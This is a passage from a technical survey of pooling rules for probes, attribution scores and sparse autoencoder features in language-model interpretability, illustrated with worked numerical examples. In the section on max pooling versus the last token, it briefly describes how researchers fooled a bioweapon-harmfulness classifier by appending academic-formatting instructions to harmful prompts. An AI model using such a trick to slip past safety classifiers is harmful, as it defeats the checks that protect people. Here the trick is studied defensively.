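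Kaplan and colleagues compared a mean directly with the last piece by adding new single tokens to Llama 2-7B for words it normally splits. They built each token's vector either from the last piece's activation or from the mean of the pieces' input and output embeddings, and briefly trained a small adjustment for both versions. On Arabic Wikipedia, the model predicted 53.2% of tokens correctly with the last-piece vectors and 21.1% with the mean vectors, compared with 53.5% for the original model. On English text, the figures were 51.9% for the last piece and 47.3% for the mean. This mean uses embeddings that no layer has processed, so the result isn't evidence against averaging activations in the middle layers.

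Feucht and colleagues found that, at the last token of a multi-token word, information about the preceding tokens disappears in the early layers. A researcher who wants to know how a word was spelled or split may therefore do better with the mean than with the last token, because the mean includes the earlier tokens' activations.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, relied on these findings when they chose the last subword for probes of 25 models. Their probes identified English grammatical endings with 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly every layer. They didn't compare this choice with other pooling rules, and the left-to-right argument doesn't apply to the BERT models they probed.

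In contrast, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared the mean over a word's tokens, the last token and the mean over the whole sentence in eight language models, and found the mean over the word's tokens the most consistent. It scored them by adjusted mutual information, which measures how closely two groupings of the same items agree. A decoder's last token also contains information for predicting the next word. A trained probe can learn to ignore that information, but it still affects a comparison of whole vectors, which may explain why averaging worked better here.

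### From words to sentences

The left-to-right argument applies to sentences too. In a decoder, only the last token can reflect the whole sentence, and that token is often a full stop. Three studies from 2026 compared the last token's activation with pooled activations. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive text above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

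In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found no advantage for the mean over the last token, and the mean's results were less stable across layers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the mean slightly better for sentiment in three models, by 0.006 to 0.015, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Max did worse than the last token in every comparison. The test put max at a disadvantage because the probe learned its direction from last tokens only and then scored every token in the text. The paper acknowledges that this result doesn't show that a probe trained on all tokens would fail.

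Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, tested 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and hedging, in three decoders with about eight billion parameters. A window-based rule called hierarchical pooling scored highest, at 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token. The gap was wider, at 0.042 to 0.113, for concepts of medium difficulty. Changing the method for computing a concept's direction changed the score by 0.15, about ten times the effect of pooling.

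The benchmark may somewhat understate how well the last token performs. Agarwal chose each model's layer by how well the mean performed there, and for Llama that was the final layer. Busigin and Pinter avoid the final layer because it reshapes activations to predict the next token. But the ranking of rules was almost the same at the other layers tested, so the choice of layer can't explain the whole gap. Most passages were also 300 to 500 tokens long, which is a lot of text to summarise in one token's activation. The first token was among the weakest choices, as expected in a decoder, where its activation can't include information from later tokens.

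Good results from the last token don't show that models also store summaries at commas and full stops inside a text. The closest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues' character-level translation model, where separators mark the boundaries between words. A probe given only the separator identified a word's sense with up to 79.8% accuracy, and including separators improved the grammatical probes. When the model generated each output character, a separator received the most attention 31.4% of the time. Retraining the model so that it could attend only to separators lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 1.2 points from 17.2.

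These separators hold information about the words before them. But this was a recurrent network, and heavy attention to separators can mean something else in other models. Clark and colleagues found that some BERT heads attend to separators when the heads' function doesn't apply to the input. If punctuation carries summaries in a given model, a sentence vector that leaves out punctuation loses them, and merging a comma into the preceding word would attribute information about a whole clause to that word.

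### Very large activations

Some coordinates take values far larger than the rest. Li and Subramani found activations of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B were around 30 to 40. A single token with an extremely large value can dominate a pooled vector.

Suppose one coordinate is 8,000 at the first token of every text and near zero at the other tokens. Max and signed max then return 8,000 for every text, so the coordinate can't distinguish them. The sum adds the same 8,000 to every text, which leaves their order unchanged. The mean is 800 for a text of 10 tokens and 200 for one of 40, so the coordinate measures length. If the value is −8,000 instead, signed max still returns it, but max returns a value near zero from one of the other tokens.

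A very large value in one coordinate distorts comparisons of whole vectors most. Suppose two 25-token sentences have the same large value at their first tokens, so the mean of that coordinate is 320 in both. Suppose the other 1,500 coordinates have means of size 1, with opposite signs in the two sentences. The cosine similarity of the two mean vectors is still 0.97, where 1 means that they point the same way.

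Software that removes special tokens solves this problem only when the large value falls on one of them. If the tokenizer adds no opening token, the first position holds an ordinary word, so the software leaves it in. Checking the largest absolute value at each position before pooling would reveal the problem, as would comparing the results of pooling with and without the first token. Using only the last token avoids a large value at the first position.

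### What probe accuracy leaves open

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with language. Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same probes to predict it. Accuracy on grammatical endings was 40 to 60 percentage points higher than on this control. Accuracy on a word's base form was 80% to 100% in the early layers, but close to that of the control. A pooling rule could therefore score well by preserving surface clues.

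A model may also not use the information that a probe can recover. In PoolBench, the directions from the pooling rules that detected concepts best had almost no effect when Agarwal used them to push the model towards producing those concepts. Intervening in the model gives stronger evidence of use. When Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries into two tokens and asked Llama 2-7B for their capitals, it answered 88% correctly. Removing the feed-forward updates that carried the country's full name lowered this to 41%, while removing random updates lowered it to 74%. So the model uses the word it assembles at the last token, at least for these names.

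Sum, mean and max can give similar probing accuracy even if they pick out different features. Suppose feature A has the values 3 and 3 at the two tokens of every plural noun, feature B has 5 and −1, and both are zero for singular nouns. A probe separates plural from singular perfectly under either mean or max, but the strongest feature is A under the mean (3 against 2) and B under the max (5 against 3). None of these experiments compared how the rules rank features, and none tested signed max.

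## Experiments that pool attribution scores in different ways

Experiments can test attribution rankings directly by checking whether the highest-scoring part of the input is the part that mattered. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues did this in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024), using prompts that require a language model to infer a rule from examples. In one task, most of the examples look like "aa → aaaa", which fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". One decisive example, such as "vvv → vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model must then apply the rule to "i". An attribution method succeeds if it gives the decisive example the highest score.

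The study used five tasks of this kind and a simple recall task, with 360 questions each, and six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In the main experiments, Ye and colleagues summed the token scores of each example. Taking the max instead left the overall trend the same for every attribution method. They also tried averaging the input vectors of an example's tokens and computing one score for the average. This made little difference too, except for gradient times input in a task where the rule depends on either adjectives or title case. They don't explain the exception. Capital letters can change how a tokenizer splits words, so the examples in that task may vary more in token count, but this is a guess.

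The agreement between sum and max is weaker evidence than it looks. One of the four attribution methods deletes each whole example and has no token scores to pool, so the pooling rule can't affect its results. The examples are also short and similar in length. In five of the six tasks they follow a fixed template, such as "like [city] → True", but in the letter task the decisive example must differ in length from the others. If every letter is a token, the decisive example "vvv → vvvvv" has eight letter tokens and "aa → aaaa" has six. With equal token scores, the decisive example then scores a third higher under sum but the same under max.

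The result is therefore some evidence that sum and max agree on short units of similar form. It says little about sentences.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Ye and colleagues also had an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 27 billion parameters reason step by step before answering a version of the letter task. They scored how much each part of the text influenced the final answer, and here the pooling rule mattered much more. The figures are percentages:

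| Method | Decisive example first, sum | Decisive example first, max | Share on the reasoning, sum | Share on the reasoning, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the example | 11.3 | 11.3 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Gradient norm | 12.4 | 14.5 | 35.4 | 19.2 |
| Gradient times input | 14.9 | 9.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9 | 9.9 | 42.9 | 7.5 |

With ten examples in the prompt, guessing would find the decisive one 10% of the time, so none of the methods does well. Gradient times input finds it most often under the sum, and gradient norm does under the max. This change in ranking may be due to chance, because the standard error is about 1.7 points if the test used 360 questions, as the main experiments did.

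The last two columns show a larger effect. Under integrated gradients, the model's own reasoning accounts for 42.9% of the attribution by sum and 7.5% by max. Length probably explains most of the difference. Suppose the reasoning has 200 tokens that score 0.1 each, and each of ten examples has 10 tokens that score 0.2 each. By sum, the reasoning gets 20 out of 40, or 50%. If the max treats the reasoning as one unit, it gets 0.1 out of 2.1, or about 5%. A reader who wants to know whether the answer came from the examples or from the reasoning would draw opposite conclusions from the sum and the max. Cutting the reasoning into sentences first, as the attribution-graph study does, would avoid comparing one long unit with ten short ones.

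Length doesn't explain everything, because the share under gradient times input is about 23% with either rule.

### Finding the sentence that contains the answer

A direct comparison of sum and max on sentences comes from Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *QUACKIE*. They used two models that judge whether a passage contains the answer to a question, and checked whether the sentence with the answer got the highest score. To test this standard, they deleted the answer sentence, which lowered the probability of "answerable" by 0.54 to 0.73 on average. Deleting everything else lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.18. The passages have five to nine sentences on average. These are the percentages of Wikipedia passages in which each method ranked the right sentence first:

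| Method | Classifier, sum | Classifier, max | Question-answering model, sum | Question-answering model, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 74.7 | 66.3 | 91.1 | 80.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 61.0 | 59.5 | 91.3 | 82.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 66.7 | 62.7 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| LIME, 100 samples | 58.0 | 57.9 | 69.9 | 68.3 |
| SHAP, 100 samples | 54.9 | 52.5 | 65.9 | 62.3 |
| Random order | 24.6 | – | 25.4 | – |

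Saliency uses the plain gradient, and SmoothGrad averages it over slightly altered copies of the input. LIME and SHAP remove random sets of words and fit a linear model to the results. SHAP weights the sets so that the fitted scores approximate Shapley values.

Rychener and colleagues repeated the test on newspaper articles, Reddit posts, Amazon reviews and a second set of Wikipedia passages, and also ran LIME and SHAP with only 10 samples. The sum did better in 63 of these 70 comparisons. For saliency, its lead ranged from 5 to 12 points. Five of the seven exceptions came from integrated gradients with the question-answering model, where the max led on every dataset by 0.7 to 4.2 points.

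The sum may owe part of its lead to sentence length. Long sentences have more words that could be the answer, and they also get larger sums when most token scores are positive. In a passage with sentences of 40, 25, 25, 20 and 20 words, if the answer is equally likely to be at any word, the longest sentence contains it 31% of the time, compared with 20% for a sentence picked at random. *QUACKIE* includes a random baseline, but it tests neither the mean nor a baseline that always picks the longest sentence, so its results don't show how much of the sum's lead comes from length.

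The max did better on a measure of how far the answer sentence stands out. This measure is the squared distance between that sentence's score and the average score of the others, divided by the variance of the others' scores. With LIME at 100 samples on the question-answering model, it rose from 41 with the sum to 176 with the max. But LIME found the right sentence slightly less often with the max, and random scores got 37, about the same as the gradient methods. So a display in which one sentence stands out sharply is not necessarily more accurate.

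### From embedding coordinates to one score per token

Gradient methods also need pooling within each token, because they score every coordinate of its input vector. If *u*ₜⱼ is the score of coordinate *j* at token *t*, two common choices are the mean and the L2 norm:

(1/*d*) Σⱼ *u*ₜⱼ  and  √(Σⱼ *u*ₜⱼ²)

The mean again ranks tokens in the same order as the sum, but the norm removes the sign of each score. Suppose a word has three tokens with three coordinates each:

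| Token | Coordinate scores | Sum | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3, −4, 0 | −7 | −2.33 | 5 |
| Second | 2, −1, 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 6, −6, 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

If the software sums over coordinates, the word's signed max is −7, from the first token, and its max is 3. If it takes the norm, as Inseq does by default for gradient methods, both rules return 9, from the third token, and the result no longer shows the word's evidence against the output.

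In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) compared the mean and the norm on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their main test assumes that an attribution method should highlight matching words in a sentence and its translation. They trained mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa on English, then scored the words of English texts and their Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. For each English word, they added up the scores of the corresponding foreign words, such as "20" and "Uhr" for "8pm". They then measured how similarly the words ranked under the two sets of scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

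A second test, on English texts with a BERT model, measured how well the scores picked out words that people had highlighted as important, where 1 is a perfect result.

| Method | Translations, mean | Translations, norm | Human highlights, mean | Human highlights, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
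| Guided backpropagation | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Saliency | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Activation | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Switching from mean to norm moves gradient times input from second-worst to best among the gradient methods on translations. Saliency hardly changes, because Zaman and Belinkov's version takes the absolute value of each coordinate before pooling, so positive and negative values can't cancel. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient, and with the norm its results match saliency's in every reported test. The two methods therefore probably start from the same gradients here and differ only in whether they keep the signs. If so, the treatment of sign is enough to change the correlation from 0.00 to 0.57.

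These results don't establish that the norm is more faithful to the model. The activation method measures only the size of a token's activations and doesn't use the prediction, yet with the norm it scores 0.70 on translations, almost the highest result. A method could score well just by giving nouns and verbs larger values than articles in every language.

The comparison also changes two things at once. The norm prevents cancellation between coordinates, and it ranks strong negative evidence near the top instead of at the bottom. Human highlights have no sign either, which gives the norm an advantage in the second test. Testing the absolute value of the mean would have separated the two effects, but Zaman and Belinkov didn't do this. However well the norm does on these tests, it can't show whether a word raised or lowered the output.

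### Removing sentences instead of words

A perturbation method can skip token scores and remove whole sentences. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons to do so, the first being that removing whole sentences leaves more natural text than removing random words. Rychener and colleagues removed either one sentence or the same number of random words from 10,000 Wikipedia passages and compared BERT's representations with those of the original texts. The distance from the original distribution was 4.1 after removing sentences and 8.6 after removing words.

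They also trained a classifier to tell the altered texts from the originals. Using BERT's representations of Wikipedia text, it was right 81% of the time when five words were missing, but only 57% of the time when a whole sentence was missing, which is not much better than guessing. For RoBERTa the figures were 86% and 70%, so removing sentences doesn't always produce texts whose representations resemble those of normal text.

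The second reason is the number of possible alterations. An average passage in their data has 137.7 words and 5.1 sentences. Each word or sentence can be present or absent, which gives about 2.8 × 10⁴¹ combinations of words but only about 34 of sentences. Twenty runs of the model cover more than half of the sentence combinations and almost none of the word combinations.

The method removes as few sentences as possible at a time and fits a linear model to the results. On the Wikipedia passages from *QUACKIE*, it ranked the answer sentence first 88.6% of the time for the classifier and 90.5% for the question-answering model, with 10 samples. LIME with summed word scores ranked it first 37.7% and 38.5% of the time with 10 samples, and 58.0% and 69.9% with 100. The benchmark suits the method because removing the answer sentence makes a question unanswerable. Summed saliency scores reached 91.1%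 for the question-answering model without removing any text, so pooling token scores can work as well when the gradients are good.

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, looked at stability. SHAP relies on random samples, so its scores differ between runs. They ran it ten times on each text and measured how much the top quarter of units overlapped from run to run, using four models related to BERT. The table gives the overlap for sentences minus the overlap for tokens, in percentage points, as the range over the four trained models:

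| Texts | Average sentences per text | Sentences removed whole | Token scores summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10 | +62 to +67 | −5 to 0 |
| Medical abstracts | 8 | +25 to +65 | −2 to +13 |
| Wikipedia articles | 117 | +12 to +36 | −17 to +8 |

Removing whole sentences made the results far more stable, but summing token scores into sentence scores mostly didn't. The benefit therefore comes from having fewer units to search, and computing token scores first loses most of it. A review with ten sentences has 1,024 possible subsets, and Zafar and colleagues allowed about 2,070 samples, enough in principle to cover them all. The gain is smallest for the Wikipedia articles, which have far too many sentences for the samples to cover every subset.

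Two models that differ only in their random starting weights should also get similar explanations. By this test, SHAP with whole sentences was 5 to 22 points more consistent than SHAP with tokens on reviews and abstracts, but 4 to 25 points less consistent on the Wikipedia articles. The overlap measure is crude for short texts. In a text of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, so the overlap between two such sets can only be 0, 1/3 or 1.

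Sentence scores locate an effect less precisely than word scores. In one of Rychener and colleagues' examples, a classifier rates a film review as negative. In the sentence with the strongest effect, the reviewer calls a character one of the worst villains they have seen and also compares him to Rhett Butler and Mickey Mouse. A reader can't tell from the sentence score of −0.17 which part mattered, while LIME's word scores single out "worst". But the reader can see from the sentence that "worst" describes the villain and not the script.

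Opposing effects within a sentence can cancel out, whether software adds up the token scores or removes the whole sentence. Rychener and colleagues accept that words may be a better unit than sentences for short texts such as tweets, and that paragraphs may suit very long texts.

### Agreement on phrases

Attribution methods often disagree about which tokens matter. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) asked whether they still select the same phrases, which are intermediate in size between words and sentences. They applied six methods to a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In one 13-token example, 12 tokens appeared in at least one method's top four. But most methods picked some part of "are standing" and some part of "are unloading", so they agreed more on the verb phrases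 than on the words within them.

Across the dataset, comparing phrases instead of tokens reduced many of the differences between methods. Some of this would happen by chance, because the texts average 24.4 tokens but only 15.3 phrases. Two methods that each pick four units at random would share, on average, 16% of their choices if the units are tokens and 26% if they are phrases. Agreement also improved when the number of selected phrases varied with the text instead of being fixed in advance.

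Kamp and colleagues compare where the top tokens fall, and they doubt that pooling the scores themselves makes sense. One method may consistently give higher scores to nouns while another gives them to the adjectives in front of those nouns, so the pooled scores would mix the model's behaviour with the method's biases. For example, punctuation makes up roughly 10% of the top four tokens for integrated gradients and for two methods that multiply by the input, although nearly every text has the same full stops and they can't inform the model's decision. Software that merges punctuation into the preceding word would pass those scores on to the word.

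### Length in deletion tests

Researchers often test attribution scores by deleting the highest-scoring units and measuring how much the output changes. When the units differ in length, the pooling rule that scores best can depend on how the test counts deletions. Suppose a text has one sentence of 20 tokens that contribute 0.05 each and two sentences of 4 tokens that contribute 0.15 each. The sums are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6, so the long sentence ranks first by sum, but the short ones rank first by mean and by max. Suppose also that contributions add up and that the model's prediction changes once deletions have removed at least 1.0. Sum then changes the prediction by deleting one sentence, or 20 tokens, while mean and max need two sentences but only 8 tokens, so sum scores better if the test counts sentences and worse if it counts tokens.

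| Order of deletion | Sentences deleted | Share of the text deleted |
|---|---|---|
| By sum | 1 | 71% |
| By mean or max | 2 | 29% |

Deletion tests favour the sum when they count deleted sentences, and the mean and the max when they count deleted tokens, even if the token scores are the same and correct in both cases. When token effects add up, deleting by sum removes the most effect for a given number of sentences, while deleting by mean removes the most effect per token at each step. The result therefore measures how well the pooling rule matches the unit the test counts.

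The same problem affects comparisons between unit sizes. Zafar and colleagues measured the share of a text's tokens that had to be deleted to change the prediction, so a lower figure is better. For BERT on film reviews, SHAP needed 15% when it scored and deleted tokens and 61% when it scored and deleted sentences. This gap doesn't mean the sentence scores are wrong, because deleting tokens can remove a few decisive words from several sentences, while deleting a sentence also removes the words around them. In a text with ten equally long sentences, deleting whole sentences can't give a figure below 10%.

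Comparing two ways of scoring the same sentences is fairer. Zafar and colleagues had to delete 68% of the text when they summed SHAP's token scores into sentence scores, compared with 61% when SHAP scored sentences by removing them whole. The second method did better for all four models on all three datasets, by 4 to 17 points.

Deletion tests may also be too noisy to separate pooling rules. In Zaman and Belinkov's experiments with gradient times input, replacing the mean with the norm raised the average drop in probability after deletion only from 0.295 to 0.315, but raised the translation result from 0.06 to 0.72. They attribute the small difference in the deletion test to the unnatural texts that deletion produces. Deleting random units with the same total number of tokens would show how much of a drop comes from the amount of text removed. Reporting the results both per unit and per token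 would show whether the same rule scores best both ways.

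## Experiments that pool sparse features over a text

SAE features are normally non-negative, so signed max gives the same result as max. Researchers mostly pool them over whole texts, where length matters far more than within a word.

Texts vary in token count, but a classifier needs one fixed-length list per text. So does a system that searches documents by their features, or a researcher looking for features that distinguish one collection of texts from another. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work of this last kind, in which a feature for food safety predicted lower restaurant ratings.

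Suppose that feature has these values in three reviews:

| Review | Sum | Mean | Max | Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, one of them at 6 | 6 | 0.3 | 6 | 1 |
| 200 tokens, 30 of them at 1 | 30 | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 tokens, ten of them at 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The sum measures the total amount of the feature in a text and is highest for the second review. The mean measures how densely the feature occurs and is highest for the third. The max measures the feature's peak strength and is highest for the first. The binary value in the last column records only whether the feature appeared, so it is the same for all three reviews.

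### Summing, then applying a threshold

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested some of these rules on tasks such as detecting toxic messages and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They used three Gemma 2 models, with 2 or 9 billion parameters. From Gemma Scope, a public collection, they chose SAEs with about 100 active features per token.

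The basic rule summed each feature over all the tokens. A second rule kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token before summing. Each rule also had a binary version, in which a feature got 1 if its sum exceeded 1 and 0 otherwise. A logistic regression then predicted the label from a weighted sum of the resulting feature values.

Gallifant and colleagues call the selection step "max pooling" and the plain sum "no max pooling". These names are misleading. The selection compares different features at one token, while max pooling compares the values of one feature across tokens. The two can give quite different results, as in this example with three tokens, where the selection keeps one feature per token:

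| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Second token | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Third token | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Strongest feature per token, then sum | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Max over tokens | 5 | 4 | 6 |

B ranks first by the sum, A after the selection, and C by the max. B is active at every token but never the strongest, so the selection removes it from all of them.

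The binary sum without selection did better than both baselines: a probe on the last token's raw activation, and TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. Selection worked better with 50 features per token than with 20. Without the binary step, it beat the binary sum in some settings, usually by a small margin, but making the selected features binary could lower scores. Gallifant and colleagues chose the binary sum as their default because it does about as well as selection and takes less computation.

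The advantage over raw activations is less clear in their detailed results for toxicity in several languages. The twelve comparisons between SAE features and hidden states cover two models, three layers, and both original and translated texts. SAE features have a higher macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) in seven comparisons, a lower one in four and the same in one, and the difference never exceeds 0.014.

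Where the SAE features clearly outperform raw activations, pooling may explain part of the gain. The SAE classifier used every token and the raw-activation probe used only the last, so they differed in both the kind of value and the number of tokens. Gallifant and colleagues considered only summing and selection within tokens, so their results don't show how the sum compares with a mean or a true maximum.

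### What the threshold does

The binary step doesn't remove the effect of text length, because it comes after the sum. A feature with the value 0.05 at 30 tokens sums to 1.5 and counts as present. A feature with the value 0.9 at one token and zero elsewhere counts as absent, although its peak is 18 times higher. A feature that totals 0.6 in one text counts as absent there, but counts as present in a text twice as long with the same density, where it totals 1.2.

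How often this matters depends on the scale of the activations. Gemma Scope SAEs set weak activations to zero, with a separate cut-off for each feature, so values as small as 0.05 may be rare. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists five sentences on which one Gemma Scope feature is between 14 and 23, but these were picked for their high values and are a poor guide to what is typical. If all active features were that strong, a threshold of 1 would only separate active features from inactive ones. Gallifant and colleagues describe it that way in one passage, as whether a feature was triggered "above zero".

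Dugan and colleagues found that the maximum values of SAE features span several orders of magnitude, so a threshold of 1 can be easy to exceed for one feature and hard to reach for another. Before training their classifier, they divided each feature by its root mean square over the training texts, which puts the features on a common scale and leaves zeros at zero.

The order of the steps matters too. For non-negative values, the sum is at least as large as the max, so any feature whose max passes a threshold also has a sum that passes it. Features that are weak at many tokens can pass on their sum alone.

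Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same threshold of 1 after taking the max, and their classifiers did worse than with the original values. Gallifant and colleagues applied the threshold after the sum, so the two results don't contradict each other. Sums vary a lot with text length, so turning them into zeros and ones may remove more noise than it does with maxima. This is a guess, since the studies also used different datasets and numbers of features.

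### The maximum compared with the last token

A classifier can also avoid pooling by using only the features at the last token. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues compared this with taking the max over the whole prompt. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons, using a small 18-layer model and the larger Claude 3 Sonnet. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets included synthetic prompts and a set labelled "human".

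The max did better than the last token on the synthetic prompts, where it let SAE features beat raw activations on every test set, but it did worse on the human set. Bricken and colleagues aren't sure why. They suggest that the max may overfit, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt and therefore more accidental patterns to learn.

Bricken and colleagues found one such pattern in a feature for academic formatting instructions, such as a request for 2,000 words with italic headers. The feature was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, mostly harmless ones, so the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of harmlessness. They then added each of three endings with similar instructions to 300 harmful prompts, and the classifier rated almost all of the 900 results as harmless. The attack also worked on a classifier that used raw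 activations, so SAE features aren't the cause. But max pooling makes a feature like this easy to trigger, because one phrase anywhere in a long prompt is enough.

Using only the last token can make the result depend on how a text ends. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished human from AI text with an AUROC of 0.82. It was active mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. The same feature would probably be of little use under max pooling, since almost every text contains a full stop.

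### A stronger baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that Bricken and colleagues had used too weak a baseline. The baseline pooled raw activations by taking the max of each coordinate over the prompt, although those coordinates probably have no special meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues report that this kind of pooling works poorly.

Their main study covered 113 classification datasets, with texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. For the pooling test they used a random subset. They took the max of each SAE feature over the text and trained a classifier on the 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. They also built a new baseline that pools raw activations by learned attention:

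score = Σₜ *a*ₜ (*x*ₜ · *v*),  *a*ₜ = exp(*x*ₜ · *q*) / Σₛ exp(*x*ₛ · *q*)

Here *x*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, and the classifier learns both *v*, the direction it scores, and *q*, which sets each token's weight. If *q* is zero, every token has the same weight and the score is a mean. If *q* is a large multiple of *v*, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest *x*ₜ · *v*, and the score is close to a max. For example, if *x*ₜ · *v* is 0, 0 and 4 at three tokens, the score is 1.33 when *q* is zero, 3.86 when *q* equals *v*, and almost exactly 4 when *q* is twice *v*. The classifier can therefore learn a rule between the mean and the max. It can also weight tokens by a property unrelated to *v*.

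| SAE features | Raw activations | SAE features win |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max over the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Max or last token | Learned attention or last token | 8.7% |

In the last row, each side used whichever of its two options did better on validation data. Pooling raises the win rate of SAE features from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the rate falls by more than half when the raw activations are also pooled. Much of the apparent benefit of SAE features therefore came from using the whole text.

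These percentages rest on few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the sample as 60 datasets, but their results table lists 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The drop from the second row to the third is therefore five datasets. On several datasets, almost every method scores above 0.99, so a method can win by a tiny margin.

Text length may affect some of these scores. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single feature at the last token separated three categories of news article with an AUROC of at least 0.988, and they attribute this to the length of the texts. When length predicts the label, a classifier can also exploit it through the sum or the max, but mostly not through the mean.

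### Detectors built on the maximum

The max remains popular in newer work. Dugan and colleagues used it to build a detector of AI-generated text whose decisions people can inspect. They ran each document through Gemma-2-2B, took the SAE features at four layers, kept the max of each feature over the document, and trained a logistic regression that sets many of the weights to exactly zero. These are F1 scores, in percent, on documents like the training data and on a separate test set:

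| Detector | Similar documents | Separate test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned as a detector | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Hand-designed features of style and grammar | 77.9 | 72.0 |
| Max-pooled SAE features | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Max-pooled features, SAE adapted to the task | 92.6 | 92.2 |

The max-pooled features generalise much better than the fine-tuned model. This shows the max can work well on whole documents, but Dugan and colleagues didn't compare it with a sum or a mean of the same features.

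The features the detector relied on suggest why the max suits this task. In a second experiment, on academic peer reviews, many of the most important features were active on only one or two tokens or on formatting characters. One, for double colons after bold section headings, was active in 54,293 reviews written by GPT-4o and in 11 written by people. Boureau and colleagues' analysis favours the max for features like this, which are very rare in one class and common in the other.

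Another of the top features was active on the word "potential". It appeared in 92,929 of the GPT-4o reviews but also in 15,012 of the human ones. For a feature like this, frequency may be informative, but a max-pooled classifier can't use it. If GPT-4o uses the word five times in a review and a person uses it once, the sum will differ by about a factor of five, while the max may hardly differ.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present SAEfarer, a tool for finding features associated with a text classifier's predictions and mistakes. The tool pools features in two ways. It counts a feature as present in a text if at least one token activates it, and then ranks features by measures such as the classifier's error rate on the texts where they are present. A separate chart shows how the predictions vary with the feature's maximum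 activation over the text.

Ranking by presence gives a passing mention the same weight as a main topic. In their example, exactly 8 features are active at each token, so a 40-token article can have up to 320 features present, and most of them may have little to do with its subject. Kerrigan and colleagues mention that ignoring padding tokens could improve the analysis. A single padding token can put a feature on a text's list under a rule based on presence, but it would add only a little to the feature's value under a mean.

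### Labels based on the strongest examples

Pooling also affects what people think a feature means, because they name it from its "most active" texts, which are normally those with the highest max over tokens. Of the three reviews in the example, the max would select the one with a single value of 6, the sum would select the long one, and the mean would select the short one in which half of the tokens activate the feature.

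Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens in a corpus. Ten of them are mentions of living rooms, with values above 20, and the other 990 are mentions of rooms in general, with values from 1 to 5. A reader who sees the top five examples will call it a "living room" feature, and that label will be wrong for 99% of the tokens where it is active. Ranking texts by sum or mean doesn't fix this, because the reader still sees only the top of the list.

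A better remedy is to sample from the whole range. Dugan and colleagues sorted documents into bins by each feature's max, added a bin of documents in which the feature was inactive, and drew examples from every bin. A language model then read ten of these documents and described the feature in at most 20 words. To test the description, they gave it to a language model with 50 documents and asked which bin each document came from. The score was the rank correlation between the guesses and the true bins. A description that fits only the extreme cases should do badly, because most of the documents come from lower bins.

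Dugan and colleagues sampled by the max and cut each document to a short snippet centred on its most active token, so they may have missed how a feature behaves elsewhere in a long document. The descriptions also tended to be too broad. If a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", and the corpus never contains "Tom" in any other context, the description will probably mention only "Tom" and still get a perfect score. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions they examined were almost exactly right, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

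By default, SAEfarer shows the snippets where a feature activates most strongly. Five doctoral students tried it, and a common request was to see the whole text. Some couldn't tell from a snippet whether the classifier had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. A feature's value also depends on words outside the snippet, so the text around the maximum may not explain it, and a snippet copied into the tool's test box may activate the feature differently than it did in the article.

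### Similar accuracy from different features

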